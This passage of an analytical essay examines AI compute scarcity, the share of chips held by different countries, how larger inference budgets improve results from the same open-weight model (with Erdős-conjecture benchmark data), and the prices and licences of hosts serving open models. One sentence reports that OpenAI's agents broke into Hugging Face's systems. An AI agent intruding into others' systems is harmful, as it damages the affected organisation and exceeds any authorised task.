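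Emberson and Sevilla warn that demand could outgrow supply, because both token counts had been rising about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. They estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Supply is 6 billion. With both growth rates unchanged, demand would overtake it in about four and a half months at the high end of that range and in about three years at the low end. Token growth is an imperfect measure of demand for large models, since some or most of it may come from small ones, and Epoch describes the newsletter in which the estimate appeared as informal and opinionated. Still, to keep up with a tenfold rise, supply would have to grow much faster than anyone has measured, and Epoch's newer index shows only 4.6-fold growth.

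If demand exceeds supply, Emberson and Sevilla expect the price of tokens from the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at busy times.

### Why compute stays scarce

Money alone does not produce compute quickly. A data centre needs electricity, processors, memory and fast links between the chips, and a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. Compute can still grow faster than the energy supply, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt and AI companies can take a growing share of existing electricity. A Stanford course page lists energy as the current limit and gives its growth as 15% a year, but OpenAI's power capacity has been tripling every year.

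Power is nonetheless a constraint in the United States. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028. Epoch's 99 sites would need about 20 gigawatts in total, including cooling. In China, the shortage is of chips. Heffernan estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use at most a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity.

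Memory is in short supply everywhere. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. This memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Ordinary memory has become expensive as well. According to Alderson, a software developer who blogs about AI, the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects little relief until new factories open in large numbers in 2028.

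Very few factories can make the processors well. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that only 26% of the advanced chips made by China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, work, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. The figures are for an older generation of technology, the best that SMIC has in mass production.

The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Publishing a model's weights doesn't add to this supply, so every new user of an open model draws on the same stock of chips as everyone else.

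### The divide between countries

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, where nearly four fifths of people live. The estimate is based on customs records and domestic production data, so it shows where chips end up, not who owns them. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data.

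*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count that used a different method, found similar shares of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China in a dataset of individual computing clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

China's total computing capacity is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the computing needs of Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but the analysts are confident only that this is right to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025.

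Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a map of chip locations doesn't show. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates China's compute in 2026 at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, about a million of them accessed through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site.

The usual reference for most other countries is a 2024 study by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford. They recorded which accelerators the largest cloud companies offered customers at each of their data centre locations. "Compute North" countries had chips suitable for developing AI, "Compute South" countries had chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries had none. Winsta (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of AI*, uses the three terms more loosely, for levels of general access to AI infrastructure.

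A later Oxford count found that 33 countries had data centres that could train or run AI and 24 had chips suitable for training advanced models, according to *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a July 2025 article in the Croatian magazine Mreža. Roughly 160 countries therefore had no such data centres.

These counts are now old for a fast-moving industry. They record only whether a country has such chips, so a country with one small cloud site is in the same category as the United States. They also leave out machines that governments and companies keep for themselves. Someone in a Compute Desert can still rent an accelerator in another country or pay a host by the token, as long as they have a good connection and a means of payment. But their country has no legal authority over those machines, and the government that does can cut off access.

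### Public compute

Governments have started programmes to provide compute outside the large companies, mostly to researchers and start-ups. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers and for cloud credits that companies donate. Credits worth $10,000 would pay for about 185 hours on the server that Spheron rents for K3, which is enough for an experiment but not for a service. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The five largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, spent that much every day and a half in early 2026.

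The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with support for start-ups and small companies, which can apply for free computing time. One of the largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips and less than 2% of the compute of Colossus 2. JUPITER has more than enough memory for K3, but 32 H100s ran the model at under 6 tokens a second in Spheron's guide, so users would do better with smaller models. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. If each chip matched Google's TPUv7, one gigafactory would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's current compute.

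CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law set up a group to design it, with a report due by January 2027, but the law provided no computing capacity and made the work depend on later funding.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, and scientists could use it to work on the most capable models without joining a private lab. Konwinski concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest labs and hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new methods. The essay gives no budget or number of chips, so it is hard to say what a member could run.

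All of these efforts aim at research and new businesses. None offers the public an everyday assistant, though that might be easier to provide. On Emberson and Sevilla's assumptions, a country of 10 million people could give each person 100,000 output tokens a day from K2.6, as much as each lawyer in the earlier example, with about 2,000 Blackwell chips for short prompts or about 6,600 for prompts of 25,000 tokens. The government would need perhaps two or three times as many to cover busy hours, which is still far fewer than in a single gigafactory. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, however, it would need about 80,000 chips before allowing for busy hours.

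## What more compute buys from the same model

Suppose two law firms download Kimi K3, and one spends $300 a month running it while the other spends $30,000. Premise 3 of the argument is that the second firm gets more and better work out of the same weights.

The extra money can buy longer reasoning before each answer, more attempts at each task, and more copies of the model working in parallel as agents that read files, run programs and report back. When any of these is used on a single task, researchers call the extra inference test-time compute. The money can also buy faster output of the same tokens.

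### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a right answer, N attempts give

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 1%, ten attempts succeed 9.6% of the time and 300 attempts succeed 95.1% of the time. The table compares the same two budgets for easier and harder tasks.

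| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65.1% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 25.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

The thirtyfold difference in budget matters most for the tasks of medium difficulty in the table. The smaller budget is enough for the easiest tasks, and neither user does well on the hardest.

A weaker model can match a stronger one by making more attempts. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 3,010 attempts to have a 95.1% chance of at least one success, ten times as many as a model that succeeds 1% of the time. When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, this chance depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of attempts, N. If the weaker model also costs a tenth as much per attempt, the two are equally good value.

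All this assumes that the user can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 300 attempts produce about 3 right answers and 297 wrong ones. The checker accepts about 15 of the wrong ones, so the user is left with about 18 candidates, of which 3 are right. Ten times as many attempts would leave about 180 candidates, and still only one in six would be right.

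A user with no way to check answers can sample many and take the most common one. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches about 98% when the user takes the majority of 101 independent answers. The same method lowers a model that is right 40% of the time to about 2%.

Attempts by the same model aren't independent, because every copy has the same training and tends to miss the same ideas. A model might have a 10% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, 100 attempts at each problem would solve 99% of the set, but this model would solve only half.

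An early test of GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in 2025, fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six in each run and eight different problems in total. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs would have solved about eleven different problems.

### The Erdős test

The best recent evidence on repeated attempts comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify proofs with almost perfect reliability.

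Each of five models had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra is a closed model, but it is relevant here because Epoch AI tested the same version with different budgets.

The first such comparison happened by accident. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged for its tokens at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. With nearly double the intended budget, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, raising its number of solutions from two to three, though Adamczewski and Bloom left the third out of the score. Astra was shown its remaining budget and might have spent it differently if the figure had been correct.

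Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Astra solved five conjectures at least once, and the total cost passed $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the first run at roughly $20,000, which is 68 budgets of $300. At Astra's actual prices, the 65 failures alone cost about $36,000. The first run therefore used about a sixth of the money and found three of the five solutions.

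Astra solved two of the five conjectures on every attempt (six of six and four of four), a third on two of four attempts, and the other two on one of three attempts each. Epoch AI's 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed.

Astra succeeded in 7% of these 192 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have solved about 13 different conjectures. It solved only five, so a single average value of p is a poor guide to what more attempts would achieve.

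Astra might still be able to solve the remaining conjectures despite its 172 failures. If it had a 1% chance on every attempt, it would fail 172 times in a row about 18% of the time. At about $1,100 per attempt, the average cost in Epoch's experiments, 300 attempts at each of the 56 would cost about $18 million. That would solve about 53 of them if the chance is 1% and none if it is zero. Very few mathematicians could afford to run this test, though a large AI company could.

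The costs of the successful attempts also give some idea of what a longer run buys. Adamczewski and Bloom list 14 successes, with the price of each:

| Spending limit per attempt | Successes that cost less than this | Different conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 1 |
| $200 | 6 | 2 |
| $300 | 10 | 2 |
| $500 | 12 | 4 |
| $700 | 13 | 5 |
| $1,400 | 14 | 5 |

A user who could spend only $100 on each attempt would have solved one conjecture, with some luck, because Astra's six solutions to it cost between $47 and $271. Raising the limit from $300 to $700 would have solved three more conjectures. Beyond $700, Astra only repeated a solution it had already found for less. This table is a rough guide, since Epoch AI didn't set out to vary the budget systematically.

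The 14 successes together cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went on failed attempts. A claim that a model solved a famous problem for a few hundred dollars leaves out the cost of the failures, and whoever is paying can't know in advance which attempts will fail. thezvi makes a similar objection to a headline cost of $2,000 for OpenAI's own results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

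Others have since solved more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, counted 17 solutions by 29 October, including the five from its own attempts. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So at least 12 of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve in Epoch's attempts were solvable, though a better model may explain the later solutions just as well as a bigger budget does.

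Few fields have a checker like Lean, and even in mathematics using it takes a lot of work. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

The alternative is to have people check the work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty experts reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, a mathematician who generated 300 attempts at one problem would need 600 to 900 reviews. Past a certain budget, a shortage of qualified reviewers limits the result more than a shortage of compute.

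### Longer reasoning and better training

Developers can improve a model's answers by training it with more compute, and users can improve them by running it with more. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied how far one use of compute can replace the other. A model that reasons step by step uses more compute at inference but performs better than one would expect from its training alone.

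A developer can also make the opposite trade by training a smaller model on more data than would normally be efficient for its size. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that the result can match a larger model while using less compute for each token it generates. It also quotes Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb that each technique can save around a factor of ten in compute, though they warn that the amount varies a lot between techniques and subjects.

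In an example from Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. Doubling the compute for running the model allows twice as many copies and so twice the output. Doubling the training compute instead can also double the output, because a better-trained model needs less inference for the same work. Either way, the total is 3 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI adds that this trade-off between training and inference holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and that returns diminish outside it.

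MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measures the tradeoff between training and inference compute in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, one model needed 111,300 inference tokens, while a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million.

MIRI's token counts differ by a factor of about 14, although it reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. Both numbers are within the range that MIRI attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, who expected a tenfold saving in training compute to require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. MIRI also says that a weak model can't reach every score just by thinking for longer. The measurement covers only one score on one multiple-choice test, a format that gives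 unusual help to a model that can only narrow down the options.

This trade-off between training and inference compute matters for open weights because the developer pays for the training. If a company trained its next open model with ten times as much compute, then at MIRI's rate the release would help the smaller law firm as much as multiplying its inference budget by 14. The larger firm would get the same improvement for free, so it would still have a hundred times the smaller firm's budget.

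Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that rapid growth in the inference used to serve customers would somewhat reduce the importance of open weights. If a model does its best work only after very long reasoning, someone who has the weights but little compute gets a weaker system than the developer does. Ord treats inference used inside the lab during training as a separate case. Some of the gains from that inference end up in the weights and benefit everyone who downloads them.

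### Agents in parallel and faster output

Splitting a job between agents helps only with the parts that they can do at the same time. If a share s of the job has to happen in sequence, N agents finish it faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is sequential, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one and 300 agents are 9.7 times as fast. No number of agents can be more than ten times as fast as one.

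In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) makes a broader version of this argument about research. He points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one, because a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless. Experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Copies of one AI model share the same biases, so a hundred identical geniuses might make slower progress than two who think differently.

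Trammell also gives reasons to expect AI agents to cooperate better than people do. New copies need no training or introduction to the project, and they can share code and records instantly. He thinks better tools for coordinating agents will keep raising the number that can usefully work together, but he says researchers have barely studied how fast this happens. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

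Faster output helps with the sequential parts, which extra agents can't shorten. Astra's longest successful attempt in the Erdős test took 84 hours, and a user with faster hardware could have had the result days earlier. The first increases in speed add little to the cost. On Nvidia's GB300, running K3 for coding agents at 50 tokens a second for each user costs $0.080 per million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost at $0.07 at 42 tokens a second.

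Generating text faster for each user takes much more server time per token. In Openzeka's test of K3, a lone user got text nearly four times as fast as each of 64 users sharing the server, but each token took 17 times as much server time.

### How many agents a cluster can run

Agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, so a server can run many more of them than if they all generated text at once. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured this by replaying recordings of real coding sessions. Eight B300 accelerators running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 per accelerator.

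The limit was mainly memory. Once the weights were loaded, the server had room for about 43 million tokens of conversation, or 112,000 for each session. Eight B200s have two thirds as much memory but had room for only about half as many tokens, 22 million, because the weights take up the same space on both.

A much lower estimate of 4 agents per accelerator comes from Umans' test of K3, in which sixteen B300s served 64 users who were all waiting for text at once. K3 also has about twice as many active parameters per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table uses both estimates and treats every accelerator as a B300.

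| Cluster | Accelerators | Agents at 4 each | Agents at 48 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 32 | 384 |
| National assistant for 10 million people, short prompts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 96,000 |
| Planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 400,000 | 4.8 million |
| All GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 | 3.4 million | 13.6 million | 163 million |

Another benchmark suggests that even the higher estimate may be too low. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that adds simulated coding agents and records how fast the system generates text for each one. Forkast, a news site, reports that Nvidia's GB300 racks supported 91,507 agents per megawatt, with each agent receiving 20 tokens a second. If an accelerator draws about a kilowatt, that is roughly 90 agents per accelerator. But Artificial Analysis uses shorter prompts, with a mean of about 27,000 tokens, compared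 with a median of 88,000 in Quilici and colleagues' sessions. It also counts only the accelerators' power, so its figure for agents per megawatt is higher than a real data centre would reach.

The same benchmark gave only 3,551 agents per megawatt on a server with eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators. Artificial Analysis set up that server itself, so AMD's engineers might have got a better result. Even so, the number of agents per megawatt can differ by a factor of 25, partly because some operators are more skilled at setting up the software. A small organisation with a grant for hardware may get far less from that hardware than an experienced operator would.

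AI companies use their own models on a much larger scale than the law firm does. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. The agents did research and engineering, including work on future models.

On the two estimates above, 30,000 agents would need between 625 and 7,500 B300s. Renting those at Spheron's rate would cost between $3 million and $37 million a month, far more than a law firm could afford but at most about 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute. Anthropic's own models may be more expensive to run, and the estimate excludes the experiments the agents start, which could easily use more compute than the agents do.

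Anthropic could apparently afford to run many more agents than it does, so inference costs probably don't limit the number. Human supervision may be one limit. Claude, Anthropic's model, doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area of research the company measures, and a person supervises the work even where Claude leads it.

### Tasks where a larger budget matters little

Many everyday tasks are already easy enough that extra attempts add little. A model that translates a letter or summarises a contract correctly 95% of the time will get it right at least once in two independent attempts 99.75% of the time, so a user who can pay for 300 attempts gains almost nothing more. Even among the Erdős conjectures, Astra always solved two, and a second attempt at those would have wasted money.

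At the other extreme are tasks that the model can't do at any price its users would consider. Their best hope is a better model, which can make a large budget unnecessary. Four other models spent $300 on each of the two conjectures that Astra solved within that limit, and solved neither.

Checking the output is the hard part of much office work. The larger law firm could have K3 write a hundred versions of a legal argument, but somebody would have to read them, and nobody would find out which one the judge preferred until the case was over. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a reviewer has to correct every draft, more drafts mostly add to the reviewer's work.

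AI systems don't always improve with practice. Epoch AI tested whether they get better at a complex board game through experience and found that they struggled to. A person who plays a new board game ten times usually improves, but a user who pays for ten attempts by an AI system may get a beginner's play every time.

Some tasks also depend on events that more compute cannot speed up, such as a drug trial, a harvest or a reply from opposing lawyers.

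Budgets matter a great deal for tasks that are easy to check and either hard to get right or easy to divide. Examples include mathematics with a proof checker, software with good automatic tests, and some legal work. Suppose a case depends on finding one incriminating email among a million documents of 2,000 tokens each. Agents can read the documents in any order, and a lawyer can recognise the email at a glance. At Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens, K3 could read all of them for $6,000. The firm with $30,000 a month could pay for that five times, with different instructions each time, while the firm with $300 could have K3 read only one document in twenty.

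## Renting open models from competing hosts

A law firm can use Kimi K3 without owning a server with eight B300s by paying a host that has one. This is the strongest reply to premise 1.

Many customers already rent open models this way. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives its customers access to many AI models. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who probably switch models more readily than other people.

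### What hosts charge

The Beijing company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.3 on 18 August 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts. Its price page, *Z.ai* (2026), at first listed one host for the model, which charged $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. By late October, OpenRouter listed 35 hosts. About a third of the offers still matched the launch price, but one host charged $0.50 for reading and $1.505 for writing, and another charged $0.06 for reading and the full $4.40 for writing. Faster versions, at around 150 tokens a second, cost $2.10 for reading and $6.60 for writing.

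The table gives the monthly price of reading 150 million tokens and writing 30 million with three open models, assuming no discount for repeated prompts. The K2.6 prices come from *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* by TokenMonopoly, an unofficial price tracker, and the others are calculated from the hosts' price lists.

| Model | Hosts | Developer's own price | Cheapest host | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
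| GLM-5.3 | 35 | $342 | $116 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 | $263 | $204 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | $900 | $900 | none |

A host pays for accelerators and engineers but has no training costs to recover, and its rivals sell the same model. If it charges much more than its costs, customers can get the same output elsewhere, so competition should push the price down towards the cost of serving the model.

K3's hosts hardly compete on price. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted seven hosts on the day the weights came out, most of them charging the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis later found that the three cheapest hosts, including Moonshot, all charged $2.31 per million tokens for the same mix of input and output. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a large cloud company can run K3 for a third of Moonshot's lowest price,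 so large hosts could apparently charge less. The most likely reason they don't is that K3's licence requires them to make a deal with Moonshot first.

Customers can still save money on Kimi K3 in other ways. The host Doubleword halves the price for work that can wait overnight. Artificial Analysis tested the model on its low reasoning setting and paid an average of $1.81 per task on the host Nebius and $2.37 on Moonshot's own service, perhaps because Nebius recognises more of the repeated text and bills it at the lower rate.

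Closed models of similar ability cost more. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026), the best open model scores three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability and costs 60% as much. It scores two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and costs 30% as much. If that open model is K3, as its price suggests, the work in the table would cost about $3,000 on Fable 5.

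Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* gives a much bigger price difference, with hosted open models generally costing less than a tenth as much per token as frontier models. Both figures can be right, because K3 is unusually expensive for an open model. The cheapest K2.6 host would charge about 7% of the Fable 5 price. None of these comparisons accounts for some models using more tokens than others to finish the same task.

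### How far behind open models are

A cheaply hosted open model is a poor substitute for a closed service if it is much worse. Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question, and it averaged four months.

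"Not clearly better" is a test generous to open models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. By 28 May, K2.6 was therefore at least six months behind on the stricter test.

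The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and about 7 points.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, and the index leaves out any model without enough public results.

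*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those servers may run the models badly. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that simple test set-ups leave out the coding programs that developers train their models to use.

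Several organisations have measured the lag since May. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested hacking skill, and so did Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* page collects its research on these models.

| Measurement | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
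| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The gap AISI measures in hacking has narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. But CAISI, its US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On Mozilla's figures, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If a closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open model can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

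Mozilla also puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. At that rate they would catch up in under a year, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the lag has grown slightly. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's, and it is not a sound basis for a forecast.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. The time has halved with each era, to 4.8 months in the current one, when K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5. This trend is based on three data points, and closed-model companies had newer models by the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, though K3 scores higher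 on their own tests.

The gap between open and closed models varies by task. DevRev, a business software company, told Gillin that the two do almost equally well on its test of routine office work. But Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which under the usual Elo formula means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

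### What renters gain from public weights

On one October day, GLM-5.3 was available 99.78% of the time through OpenRouter, which can move requests between hosts. Without that ability, it would have been available 95.68% of the time, equivalent to about 62 minutes of failures in a day instead of 3.

Different hosts' copies of an open model are nearly, but not always exactly, the same. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* tested 11 hosts on the same questions, and their accuracy ranged from 95% to 101% of a reference version's. Databricks scored lowest and accepted only 205,000 tokens at a time, while the others accepted a million.

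Other hosts can keep selling an open model after its developer withdraws it, whereas the developer of a closed model can switch it off. The closest real example is K3, which Amazon and other hosts still offered in late October, after Moonshot had moved on to K3.1 Pro. The example is imperfect because Moonshot still offered K3 too. OpenRouter also lists several GLM models that Z.ai replaced long ago.

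Hosts have no duty to keep a large model loaded, however, and little reason to do so for a few customers. A firm that depended on a model nobody else wanted would have to rent its own server, which costs about $39,400 a month for K3.

Companies can train an open model further on their own data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5 instead of training from scratch. Smaller companies often adapt open models for narrow jobs such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions.

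Renting can bring back restrictions, though. Databricks forbids customers who use Kimi models on its service from training a competing AI system on the outputs.

**Keeping data private.** The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI all test Chinese open models through outside hosts that promise not to retain data, so the models' developers never see the questions. They couldn't do this if only the developers could run the models. The law firm could do the same with its clients' files, though it would have to trust the host.

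Open weights can also help when a closed model's developer is the problem. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Hosts need the same chips

When Moonshot launched K3 as a paid service in mid-July, demand overwhelmed its accelerators. *Open Weights, Many Winners*, from the investors' newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence, says Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within 48 hours, while Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says it took three days. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, after which other hosts could serve K3 from their own machines.

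Publishing the weights therefore relieves a shortage at one company by spreading demand across many companies' chips, but it can't relieve a shortage that affects all of them at once. Demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August, the first such rise for an open model. Other hosts could undercut DeepSeek only if they had spare accelerators.

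Mozilla also surveyed about 1,400 developers. High infrastructure or compute costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%, followed closely by security (26%) and maintenance (24%). Developers who had given up on open models were no more likely to complain about cost than those who still used them, but they were more likely to mention difficulty operating the models. The price of compute doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for these developers, but the survey didn't cover people who can't write software.

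### Licences are tightening

A developer can publish weights and still restrict who sells them. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for K2 added one condition to a standard permissive licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name.

The licence for Kimi K3 goes further. Any company that sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a commentary on the licence, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

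K3's licence doesn't restrict internal use, so its terms are loosest for those who already have the hardware. A bank with its own cluster can run K3 for its staff without asking Moonshot, while a host that serves people without clusters has to negotiate.

The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, retelling a Reuters report, says that Moonshot has sought up to 30% of the revenue from K3 in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Some smaller platforms have already signed revenue-sharing deals, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. If a host must hand over a share of its revenue, competition can push its price only so low:

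lowest sustainable price = cost of serving ÷ (1 − share)

With a share of 30%, the lowest price is 43% above the cost of serving.

Not every developer is tightening its licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell the model, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Alderson thinks licences are tightening overall but acknowledges that DeepSeek's have become more permissive. He worried that Meta had stopped releasing weights, but Meta has since released the weights of some newer models.

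Governments could also narrow the choice. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten for August were Chinese, and the US Treasury Secretary has suggested putting Moonshot, a Chinese developer, on trade blacklists. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models over the summer but decided against it. A ban could stop American hosts from selling access to the models, though it would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

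### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

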